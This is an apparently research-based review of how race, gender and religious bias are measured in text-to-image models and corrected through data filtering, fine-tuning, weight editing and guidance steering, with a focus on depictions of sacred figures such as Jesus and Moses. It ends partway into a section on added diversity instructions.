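Published accuracy figures can hide how often classifiers misidentify race. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace and CLIP identified race correctly in 95 to 96% of generated faces, but only after the researchers dropped the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because classifiers confuse them so often. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared DeepFace's labels with human labels on 1,110 images and found that DeepFace did worse on Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian faces, which it often confused with each other or labelled White. Balestrio's finding that two commercial models drew almost only white people relied on DeepFace, so a human might have labelled some of those people Middle Eastern. DeepFace also had trouble with greyscale images, such as the old-fashioned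 portraits that Stable Diffusion 2 drew of Jews.

### Why the labels disagree

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, traced part of the disagreement to the classifiers' training data. They trained one classifier on each of four face datasets, all using the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian, and had the four classify photos of people from eight ethnic groups. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labellers. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians and 0.35 for the Balochi, who live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Each group had only 27 to 49 photos.

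Khan and Fu conclude that the collections define each race partly by a stereotype, so the classifiers agree mainly about people who fit the stereotype. It is unclear which of the four labels applies to Middle Eastern people. Khan and Fu also cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, so raters from one country may share a way of classifying faces.

In principle, an auditor can correct for label error. Suppose a set of pictures contains only White and Middle Eastern figures. The software labels a White figure White with probability s, and a Middle Eastern figure White with probability f. If the true White share is w, then

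observed share = s·w + f·(1 − w)

and therefore

w = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the software labels 95% of pictures of White people as White, and 82% of all the pictures as White. The true share is about 76% if it mislabels 40% of pictures of other people as White, but only 63% if it mislabels 60% of them. To measure this error rate, the auditor needs pictures that people agree show someone Middle Eastern, and Wei and colleagues' raters could not agree on them. Reporting a range and publishing how the raters' votes split is more honest than reporting a single figure.

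Some researchers exclude images that annotators disagree about. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used three annotators to label perceived gender in each test image and replaced any image on which they were unsure or disagreed. The same rule in an audit of religion would discard ambiguous figures and keep those with the most obvious religious signs.

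Automatic gender labels can be wrong. For example, software has mistaken robed men for women. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared automatic detectors with manual labels and found that some overestimated the bias by 27%.

### Paintings and crowds

Most face classifiers are trained on photographs, but many pictures of sacred figures look like paintings. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) found that object-recognition programs performed worst when trained only on photographs and tested on artwork. Photographs of an object vary far less than artworks of it, so the programs had learned too narrow a range of appearances. Those programs are old, but *ArtFace* (2025) still describes face recognition in artworks as particularly difficult, because labelled examples are scarce, styles vary and portrait painters interpret their sitters. These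 studies concern recognising objects and particular people, so neither shows how often software mislabels a painted figure's ethnicity.

Face-detection software can also exclude paintings before anyone labels them. Wei and colleagues discarded images in which their software found no face, which excluded cartoons and other unrealistic pictures. Suppose a model produces 100 pictures of Moses, of which 50 look like paintings and 50 look like photographs. If 48 of the paintings and 34 of the photographs show a White man, the White share is 82%. But if the software finds no faces in the paintings, the auditor will report 68%. Auditors should therefore count the discarded images and label them by hand.

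Researchers could also test their classifier on art first. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on one kind of image may be unfair on another. They collected 100,000 faces from photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and at least three people labelled each one.

Classifiers can also label the wrong person in a crowded image. *BiasIG* rejects classifiers like FairFace because they often confuse the main figure with people in the background. In a picture of Moses leading the Israelites, such a classifier might label one of the Israelites instead of Moses.

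### Judges that may share the stereotype

An auditor can tell a vision-language model which figure to look at, but the model's labels also contain errors. *BiasIG* compared five models' labels for 1,000 generated images with those of ten trained people. Four of the five judged sex correctly at least 97% of the time, but accuracy on race ranged from 71% to 89%. One model reached 98.6% on race after further training. That shows close agreement with this panel, which had Black, White, Latino, Chinese, Malaysian and Indian members but nobody listed as Middle Eastern.

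A model used to score images may also have learned the stereotype it is supposed to detect. *CuRe* (2025) points out that auditors typically use a CLIP model trained on LAION's collection of two billion image-caption pairs, which developers also used to train many popular image models. If the captions in that collection associate "Jewish man" with a black hat, CLIP and the image model can both learn the association. CLIP would then rate a man in a black hat as a better match for the prompt than a man without one, and the audit would count the stereotype as a success.

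Using several judges doesn't solve this, because models that learned from similar web pages can all make the same mistake. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), the bias scores from three vision-language models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that its judges agreed 82% and 91% of the time, and treats this as evidence that they are reliable.

A better test is to compare the automatic judges with people who know the culture. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) wrote 983 prompts about life in ten countries, 14% of them about religion, and generated 3,637 images from them with four models. Three people from the country concerned rated each image. The best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the raters' overall scores, compared with 0.42 between the raters themselves. The written explanations that came with this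 automatic score matched the raters' complaints poorly, averaging 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5.

One of their examples is a Hindu wedding without a priest or sacred fire. The prompt mentions neither, so a score that checks only the prompt's words can't detect the omission. *Culture in Action* (2025) found even weaker correlations for pictures of social activities. Scores for how well image and text match correlated below 0.15 with human ratings of cultural faithfulness, and scores from two vision-language judges correlated at only 0.10 and 0.20. The paper's own method, which also penalises exaggerated and invented details, reached 0.42 to 0.47. Neither study reports these correlations separately for religion.

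Vision-language judges do better on general tasks. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.70, about as closely as two people's ratings correlate with each other. So an auditor can reasonably use a model to check whether a picture contains a cross, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a shrine looks right. To test whether a judge's ethnicity labels depend partly on clothing, the auditor can edit a headscarf out of some pictures and see whether the labels change.

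### Wording, seeds and versions

Sampling causes errors even when every label is right. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested five wordings for each of 20 occupations on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 images per wording. It studied gender, not religion. The share of men varied between wordings, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest.

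Chance could explain much of this variation. Men made up about 76% of all the images. With 20 independent images and a true share of 76%, the standard deviation is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 20) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points, even if the wording has no effect. It is smaller for occupations that are almost entirely male, so wording probably mattered as well. With 400 images per wording it falls to about 2 points, which would be enough to detect a moderate difference between pictures of "Jesus" and "Isa".

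Auditors should use many random seeds and, if the system allows it, the same seeds for every wording, as Gupta and Brown did. They should also report the seeds clearly. Wei and colleagues, for example, write in one place that all their experiments used a fixed seed and in another that they fixed no seed. They may have fixed only the start of a longer random sequence, but readers can't tell.

Hosted systems add complications that the auditor can't see. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, noticed that Gemini's images for similar prompts were suspiciously alike when people requested them within a short time, even from different accounts. They suspected that Gemini was reusing intermediate results, but couldn't confirm it. If they were right, 100 images from one afternoon contain less information than 100 independent ones. An auditor can spread the requests over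 several days and check for near-duplicates. The auditor should also label the saved image rather than the one on the screen, because the two sometimes had different faces or clothes.

Hidden prompt revision makes it hard to tell which part of a system caused a result. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, for example, a language model added details such as "woman" and "late 40s" to neutral prompts. If the system returns the revised prompt, the auditor can count traits separately in the text and in the picture. Otherwise, the auditor can describe the product as a whole but can't attribute the result to the image model.

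Results also change between model versions, and newer versions aren't always less biased. Gupta and Brown found 77% men in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They ran all four at 512 × 512 pixels, which may have affected the comparison because the developers designed the last two for larger images. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a different, combined score and found slight improvement from version 1.1 to 3.5. It also found more bias in models adapted for art and animation, styles that people may well choose for religious pictures.

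A company can replace a hosted model without changing the model's name, and none of these studies measured how much such updates matter. An auditor can repeat a small set of prompts every month and compare the results. If the judge is also a hosted model, the auditor should have it relabel some of the old pictures, because a change in those labels means that the judge has changed.

### What should a sacred figure look like?

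If every image were labelled perfectly, researchers would still have to choose a reference distribution to compare the images with, which can be difficult for an ordinary job. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of a "cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure is an average across janitors (about 29% women) and housekeepers (about 89%).

Smith and colleagues reviewed English-language research on bias and fairness in text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. They distinguish three standards of fairness: equal shares for all groups, shares that match real-world statistics, and equal image quality for every group. They report that researchers often adopt equal shares without justifying them, and that a model can reach a 50/50 split while still serving one group badly. They found that few researchers specify how close a model must come to the target.

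An auditor could, for example, require that European-looking figures make up less than 20% of a model's pictures of Jesus, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit. A model that produced 12 such figures in 100 pictures would pass, because the Wilson interval is 7.0 to 19.8%, but one that produced 15 would fail, because the interval is 9.3 to 23.3%.

The survey does not discuss religion. Its first two standards concern how often groups of people appear, but Jesus was one man, so the right mix of depictions of him is harder to define. An auditor has at least four candidates for that mix.

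Historical plausibility is the natural choice for a textbook, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on later art. But it gives a range of appearances for a population, not an individual's face, and it doesn't apply to a deity such as Ganesha. It also requires the auditor to identify faces as Middle Eastern, which people and software often get wrong.

Using a tradition's own iconography as the standard respects the people for whom the figure is sacred and keeps the figure recognisable. For Rama, believers can cite a description in scripture. But it is hard to decide whose iconography counts, since Ethiopian and Italian painters gave Jesus different faces, and the tradition with the most pictures online would easily dominate. Old conventions can also reflect prejudice. Some medieval painters gave Judas the features of an antisemitic caricature but made the other apostles, who were also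 Jews, look European.

Another option is to match depictions to the world's believers, so that people who pray to Jesus can see themselves in him. More Christians now live in sub-Saharan Africa than in any other region, so this would considerably change how he is depicted by default. But a religion's spread doesn't alter what its founder looked like. Moses is sacred to Jews, Christians and Muslims, and the makeup of their combined population would be little evidence of how an ancient Hebrew looked.

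A target of equal shares for each group requires no claim about history or theology and makes no group the norm, which is attractive when nobody knows what a figure looked like. But it treats an East Asian Moses as being as likely as a Middle Eastern one, and a model could meet it with the same beard and robe in every picture.

Communities have long painted sacred figures in their own likeness. European artists did so with Jesus, as Ethiopian and Korean artists did. This is a good defence of the paintings but a weaker one of the models, because churches chose different pictures for their own members, while a global tool with one default gives everyone the same community's likeness. Users can ask for something else, but the request may fail, as it did when Stable Diffusion drew only Asian men for "monk who is black".

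No single reference suits both images for history lessons and images for worship. An auditor can report how much a model's images differ from two or three references and explain what each reference is for.

### Asking the people in the picture

Kiden and colleagues first planned a checklist of cultural features for scoring images. They dropped the idea after workshops with 34 people, some of whom warned that no universal test could capture a culture. Instead, they asked people to judge images of their own countries.

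Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators took part. They came from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The team wrote 13 prompts for each country and used Gemini to make three images per prompt, 312 in total. Evaluators wrote down what they expected, rated each image for realism, stereotypes and demeaning content, rated their own feelings about it, and then discussed the results in groups.

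One study found stereotypes in nearly 75% of its images, whereas Nayak and colleagues' raters had flagged only 10 to 16%, depending on the model. The studies used different models and prompts, but they also differed in method. Nayak and colleagues made one image per prompt for each model, which they acknowledge makes stereotypes hard to identify. A person who sees one picture of a Mexican in a colourful shawl may not recognise the stereotype until the next two pictures show the same thing.

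Kiden and colleagues found disagreement within communities. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over all the questions, alpha ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group. In the Swiss group, the only German speaker objected to Bavarian lederhosen that the French speakers had accepted as Swiss. The researchers calculated no automatic scores, so their study can't show where communities and software disagree.

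What evaluators said could also differ from how they rated the images. The Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of families, but in discussion they complained about how often the families were drinking, which an audit using only the ratings would have missed.

The groups were small, and the results mostly concern people, families, breakfasts and birthdays. A religious audit using this method should probably recruit several kinds of believers, because Catholics and Ethiopian Orthodox Christians might disagree about images of Jesus as much as the Swiss participants did about lederhosen.

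### Which claims can an audit support?

An audit is most reliable when it compares two prompts or two models, because labeling errors can't create a difference between them if the error rates are the same for both. The errors can still shrink a real difference. Under the correction formula above, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), so if s is 0.95 and f is 0.4, a real gap of 20 percentage points appears as 11. The error rates may not be the same if, for example, one model makes photographs of Jesus and the other makes oil paintings.

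To claim that a model is skewed, an auditor also has to name the reference, justify it and show that the labels are accurate for the groups concerned. "Gemini draws Jesus as too white" is incomplete, and a version that others can check would be "At least 70% of these pictures show a European-looking man, which historians consider improbable for a first-century Judean."

Counting pictures can't establish harm, because the same kind of picture can affect people differently. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every image of their country but called none demeaning, and thought the idealised scenes might help tourism. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of the images of Uganda demeaning and feared that pictures of grass-thatched huts would keep visitors away. The study did not test either expectation about tourism. To show harm, researchers need evidence from the people affected, such as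 the complaints that students in India submitted, or records of how much effort users need to get an acceptable picture. One workshop participant from Myanmar tried almost every AI platform he could find and couldn't get an image that looked Rohingya.

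## Can the training data or the model be corrected?

Developers can try to correct a text-to-image model by changing its training data, training it further, editing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or steering it while it generates a picture. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on the gender and ethnicity of people in various jobs. Religion is only a minor part of their experiments, so most of the evidence about sacred figures is inferred from how each method works.

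### Filtering and rebalancing the data

Removing one kind of image from the training data can change who appears in the images a model generates. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and removed about 5% of its dataset. Most of the removed images were harmless, because OpenAI had set the classifiers to miss as few violent and sexual images as possible. It then compared versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, trained on the unfiltered and filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered version generated almost only images of men.

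OpenAI suspected that filtering removed women disproportionately because they appeared more often than men in sexualised pictures, and because the classifiers themselves might be biased. Consistent with this, filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two causes. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes an already rare group at a higher rate than others.

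Filtering violent images out of the training data could also skew how religious figures are depicted, though OpenAI reports no counts for religious words. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of Jesus, of which 300 show the crucifixion. If a violence filter removes half of the crucifixions and 2% of the other pictures, the crucifixion's share falls from 30% to about 18%. Pictures of the goddess Kali, who wears a garland of severed heads, might be removed at an even higher rate.

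OpenAI's remedy was to give the surviving images different weights in training. A small classifier estimated whether each image x was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered data, and the weight was

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. But the method only restores the mix that existed before filtering, so it leaves the biases of the original data, which OpenAI left for other work. It also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

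A developer could also give some pictures more weight than others during training. In the earlier invented example, 900 captions named Jesus without describing him, and 810 of their pictures showed a European-looking man. The developer would have to count each of the other 90 pictures nine times to give them the same total influence as the 810. The model might then learn to copy those 90 pictures too closely. The developer would also have to find them, and the ethnicity labels that Girrbach and colleagues produced for LAION-400M are least reliable for groups such as Middle Eastern people.

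Removing near-identical pictures is a safer way to reduce the weight of famous paintings in the training data, although different paintings with the same face remain. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its dataset this way, and human raters slightly preferred images from the model trained on the smaller set.

More detailed captions mainly make a figure's appearance easier to change on request. To vary the default appearance as well, a developer could caption each picture in a varied set twice, once with a full description and once with only the figure's name. This is plausible, but the studies discussed here didn't test it on sacred figures.

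### Small collections chosen by people who know the culture

A developer can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further, on a few hundred carefully chosen pictures instead of repairing billions of web pictures. For *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues collected 150 to 200 pictures each for China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. At least five people per country, who had each lived there for at least five years, chose the pictures and wrote the captions. The pictures covered nine categories, including "religion and festival".

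With so few examples, a model can easily memorise the pictures instead of learning what they have in common. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. They also used Stable Diffusion's mistakes as counterexamples. The original model drew a version of each real picture with the same layout, and training pushed the new model's output towards the real picture and away from that version. The comparison used broad visual features rather than individual pixels.

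Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked the pictures in 766 comparisons. They found those from the fine-tuned models more culturally relevant and less offensive than those from ordinary Stable Diffusion, and the counterexamples improved the results further. This finding combines all the categories, so it doesn't show whether pictures of worship improved.

The collection also has very few pictures of religion. If the nine categories were equally large, India would have about 20 pictures for all its religions and festivals. Five contributors from one region could easily repeat the problem that Indian testers reported, in which "a religious Indian" always meant a Hindu.

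Larger collections exist for some cultures. *CRAFT* (2025) describes a dataset of Russian, Soviet and post-Soviet culture in 17 categories, which its creators used to adapt the model Kandinsky 3.1. Japanese Stable Diffusion used a much larger set, and *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) regards such projects as generally successful. It also notes that this approach isn't possible for cultures with little material online. Liu and colleagues add that nobody can check millions of pictures for stereotypes by hand.

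Curated training sets suit a religious community that wants its own model. An Ethiopian church could choose 200 icons, caption them in its own words and train a model on them to get pictures closer to its tradition. A company that used the same icons for a global product would only replace the European Jesus with an Ethiopian one, unless it combined several traditions and decided how much weight to give each.

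Another option is to train a model on pictures it generates itself. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model on images generated from prompts that combined many ethnicities, genders, age groups and professions, then testing it with prompts that left those traits out. Users consistently preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures. This approach is limited to what the model already draws well. Stable Diffusion drew no Black monks even when Shin and colleagues asked for one, so its pictures could not have been used to train a model to draw them.

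### Training towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train directly on the mix of people in the output. The developer chooses categories and a target share for each. The model draws a batch of pictures, a classifier labels the faces, and training changes the model so that the next batch comes closer to the target. The objective has three parts:

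L = L_align + λ₁ L_img + λ₂ L_face

The first part, the distributional alignment loss, is

L_align = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of pictures in the batch, h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate for picture i, and yᵢ is the category the picture should have. CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from yᵢ. The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] drops any picture for which cᵢ, the confidence in yᵢ, is below the threshold C.

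The method chooses the categories yᵢ by repeatedly drawing a set of labels from the target mix and matching them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change. If nine of ten pictures show men and the target is half women, the method will mostly pick the pictures of men that the classifier scores as least clearly male, and push those towards showing women.

L_img penalises differences between each new picture and the one the original model would have generated from the same noise. L_face keeps the faces realistic by comparing them with photographs of real people. The λs set the weights of these two terms.

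The researchers also had to change how the training signal travels back through the roughly 20 generation steps. The exact calculation multiplies the effects of all the steps together, which made the signal so large and erratic that a trial run learned nothing in 1,000 rounds. Training worked after they left out the multiplied terms.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the people depicted, averaged over all pairs of groups. It is 0 when all groups are equally common. When everyone depicted belongs to one group, the score is 1 for two genders and 0.5 for four racial groups.

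| Version of the model | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained for gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Trained for race only | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Trained for both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The last row is close to the best possible result. Even a perfectly balanced model would, by chance, score about 0.10 for gender with 60 pictures per prompt and about 0.06 for race with 80.

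Correcting some traits can make others worse, and this can go unnoticed if those others aren't being tracked. The middle rows show that correcting race alone slightly worsened gender balance. Correcting both reduced the share of people aged about 40 or over from 20% to 15%. Shen and colleagues fixed this by adding a 25% target for this age group, and reached 24.8%.

Training the image network instead of the text encoder sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people saw as the other. The model had partly learned to produce images that the classifier mislabeled, so an audit using the same classifier would overstate the improvement.

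The correction also worked on paintings, but less well for race than for gender. With the prompt "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the gender score fell from 0.80 to 0.23, while the race score fell only from 0.45 to 0.31. The weaker correction for race matters for pictures of sacred figures because many of them look like paintings.

Shen and colleagues didn't test religion, and their categories would not work for Moses or Jesus. They merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one category because their classifiers confused some groups. A European-looking Jesus and a Judean-looking one would both fall into that category, so the training would not favor either.

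Clothing would be a further problem, because the alignment loss is computed only from the face, while L_img penalizes changes to the rest of the picture. If the original model drew a Jewish man in a black hat and his face already matched the target, the training would push the model to keep the hat.

### Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning changes a model gradually over many rounds. UCE, the method introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), calculates the new weights in one step, which takes less than a minute. It edits cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words to the picture. Its two tables of weights convert each word's embedding into a key, which influences where in the picture the word matters, and a value, which determines what the word contributes there.

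To edit "Moses", the developer makes one list, E, of concepts to change and another, P, of concepts to keep, such as "Abraham" and "Aaron". UCE looks for the weights W that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

Here c is the embedding of a concept, W₀ is the old table of weights and vᵢ* is the new output that the developer wants for concept i. The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their new outputs, and the second measures how far the protected concepts have moved from their old ones. The solution is

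W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Each term has its own job:

- vᵢ*cᵢᵀ ties the embedding of an edited concept to its new output.
- W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ ties the embedding of a protected concept to its old output.
- The second bracket records how strong the embeddings are and how much they overlap. Its inverse (the ⁻¹) corrects for this, so that similar concepts don't distort each other more than necessary.

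A toy example with single numbers shows the compromise. Suppose the embedding of "Moses" is 1, that of "Abraham" is 0.8 and the old weight is 2, so the old outputs are 2 and 1.6. The developer wants 3 for Moses and no change for Abraham. The new weight is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8²) / (1² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.61. Moses's output rises only to 2.61, and Abraham's rises from 1.6 to 2.09. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the method can usually separate two names much better.

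To correct a bias, UCE sets the new output by adding some of each attribute to the concept:

v* = W₀(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₚaₚ)

The a's are embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and the α's control how much of each to add. The method generates test images, classifies them with CLIP and adjusts the α's until each attribute's share of the images is within 5 percentage points of its target. It then moves the finished concept to the protected list, because editing the next concept could otherwise undo the correction.

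UCE reduced Stable Diffusion's average deviation from an even split of men and women across 35 professions from 0.67 to 0.22, which corresponds to a split of 61 to 39. TIME, the earlier editing method that UCE builds on, reduced it to 0.44.

Shen and colleagues got a much weaker result when they compared UCE with their own method. When the target is an even split, their gender score is mathematically the same measure. Their original model also scored 0.67, but UCE lowered it only to 0.59. They used different occupations and wordings, and researchers may not set up a rival's method as carefully as their own. Still, a developer shouldn't assume the better figure will hold for new prompts.

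For race, Gandikota and colleagues show only sample pictures, because they consider automatic labels too unreliable. Their categories don't include Middle Eastern people. They also found that specifying one attribute affects others. Stable Diffusion drew men in 48% of its pictures of "a black person" but in 96% of its pictures of "a native american person". Adding "Middle Eastern" to "Moses" might add a headscarf or a desert, and perhaps a gun, given the associations that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION.

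The UCE test most relevant to religion erased objects altogether, and one of the ten objects was a church. Software recognised a church in 74% of the pictures that were supposed to show one before the edit, and in 8% afterwards. Pictures of the other nine objects remained as recognisable as before. A developer could presumably erase crosses the same way to remove them from pictures of the Last Supper, but Christians who asked for a cross would no longer get one.

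Making many edits also damages the model. Erasing the styles of up to 100 artists had little effect on ordinary pictures, but erasing 500 made them much worse. A company that corrected every prophet, saint and deity separately might also make too many edits, although nobody knows how many is too many when the edits add variety instead of erasing a style. More recent methods include Concept Sliders (2024), which Smith and colleagues describe as small add-on modules that transform a biased concept.

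### Steering the model while it draws

A developer can also adjust each picture as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. In 2023 *Fair Diffusion* introduced a method that adds extra instructions to ordinary guidance. While the prompt steers the picture towards "firefighter", the extra instructions steer it towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The system chooses the direction at random for each picture, so a probability of 50% should produce about half women. It uses a lookup table to identify which prompts need this treatment.

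The researchers tested about 150 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. After steering, the median share of women was between 46% and 54% in both the male-leaning and the female-leaning occupations. The composition of the pictures mostly stayed the same. Some occupations still missed the target. "Dishwasher", for example, often produced a picture of a machine. Instructions for non-binary people gave unstable results.

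An equivalent correction for Moses would suppress the long white beard in half the pictures. It would work only if the model could already draw him convincingly without one. *Fair Diffusion* also warns that its definition of fairness requires every attribute to be "known, definable, measurable, and separable".

*FairGen* (2025) describes a later method that steers the unfinished picture towards any mix the developer sets. It explicitly leaves open which mix would be fair. Smith and colleagues point out that such steering methods slow generation because they add calculations at every step.

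#### Finding the features inside the network

Some newer methods search a model's internal activity for the features that produce a bias. This activity is hard to interpret because each unit in the network responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts the activity into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable thing, such as a moustache.

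Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a classifier to work out which entries most affected a trait, and then strengthened or weakened only those. They report the distance from equal shares, where 0 means equal, averaged over four occupations in Stable Diffusion:

| Trait | Original | Adjusted features | A fine-tuning method |
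|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.746 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.198 |

For gender, this is roughly a change from a 90–10 split to 53–47. The result for race was much weaker, although adjusting the features changed the rest of the picture less than fine-tuning did. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble identifying some racial features and that strong adjustments reduced picture quality. Some features also affected more than one trait. A side-on pose, for example, was linked to both age and gender because such pictures often showed older men.

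A similar method works on the text encoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes finding features in Stable Diffusion's word embeddings and strengthening them to change the picture. The experiment didn't test for bias, but it is relevant to sacred figures because those embeddings partly encode the link between a name and an appearance.

These methods still begin with a trait that somebody has chosen. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, try to find neglected traits without a list. They generate many pictures for one prompt and score each internal feature by

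s = d × (1 − ν)

ν is how often the feature is active, and d is how different its pictures look from the average, according to CLIP. Both run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A feature gets a high score if it is rare and distinctive, and a language model then describes what it shows.

For doctors, the method found women, but also a doctor in a framed portrait and one with a medical chart in the background. On average, the traits it found appeared in about 20% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. In a check with 25 people, the traits appeared in 7% to 26% of pictures, depending on the profession. The method also worked on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer type of model, but more of the features there were hard to interpret.

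Sreelatha and colleagues also found that suppressing a common trait doesn't make the rare ones equally common. If a developer suppressed European-looking depictions of Jesus, the model might produce almost exclusively one other type instead.

### Which traits go on the list?

Nearly all of these methods need somebody to choose the traits, the target or both.

| Correction | What the developer has to provide |
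|---|---|
| Reweighting after a filter | The unfiltered data, which serves as the target |
| Curated pictures | People to choose the pictures |
| Distributional alignment | Categories, a classifier and a target mix |
| Unified Concept Editing | Attributes, target shares and concepts to protect |
| *Fair Diffusion* | Attributes and a probability for each |
| Adjusting internal features | Labelled categories and a target mix |
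| *RAIGen* | A prompt, and later a decision about which rare traits to increase |

This approach suits gender fairly well if a developer accepts two categories, because software usually recognises them and many people find an even split reasonable. Religious dress varies far more. A list for Jewish people might include a kippah, a black hat, a headscarf and no head covering. Combined with two genders and three age groups, these four options make 24 categories. Shen and colleagues used 160 pictures per prompt to measure eight combined groups, so measuring 24 with the same precision would take 480 pictures.

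Visible signs of a faith, such as the turban, are also hard to separate from the faith itself. If a system left the turban out of half of its pictures of Sikh men, a classifier couldn't determine whether those pictures showed bareheaded Sikhs or Hindus.

The limit is less severe for a single visible trait of a named figure, such as Moses's white beard. The beard is easy to see, the name already identifies him, and a developer could ask for a white beard in half of the pictures. Unified Concept Editing or *Fair Diffusion* could treat this trait much like gender. Jesus's perceived ethnicity is harder to correct because the labels are unreliable and people disagree about what the target should be.

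Curated pictures avoid a written list, but the people who choose them make the same decisions less openly. With *RAIGen*, developers decide later, after it has found features that a model rarely draws. It might find that a model occasionally draws Moses with horns, as Michelangelo carved him, following a Latin translation of Exodus. The horns are rare, distinctive and part of an old Christian tradition, but they also resemble a feature of antisemitic caricature, so a developer might well choose not to make them more common.

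*RAIGen* also finds only what the model has already learned. Editing and steering have a similar weakness, because they rely on the model's existing representation of the attribute they add. If a model has no usable representation of what a Rohingya person looks like, training it on new pictures with suitable captions is the only one of these corrections likely to help.

Smith and colleagues found no standard benchmark for comparing these corrections. They recommend measuring bias, picture quality, fidelity to the prompt, performance on new concepts and side effects together. OpenAI tested filtering on its own models, but most of the other experiments described here used models with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and FLUX. Only the companies behind closed systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can retrain the models or edit their weights, so everyone else can only change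 the prompt.

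## Do added diversity instructions help?

People who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. A user can state the appearance they want, as in "the Last Supper with olive-skinned men", though this may not work, as happened with "monk who is black" in Stable Diffusion. The company that runs the system can also add an instruction to vary the people, usually without showing it to users. That instruction affects everyone's pictures, including those of people who asked for something specific.

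### From research prompts to hidden instructions

*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a general appeal to fairness can make pictures more varied. Its benchmark, ENTIGEN, has 246 prompts. Some are plain, such as "a photo of a lawyer", and others add a clause such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The researchers ran the prompts on minDALL·E, DALL·E mini and Stable Diffusion. They studied gender, skin colour and culture (using weddings), but not religion.

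Their score compares the numbers of pictures in two groups, a and b, over all the subjects tested:

score = Σ |a − b| / Σ (a + b)

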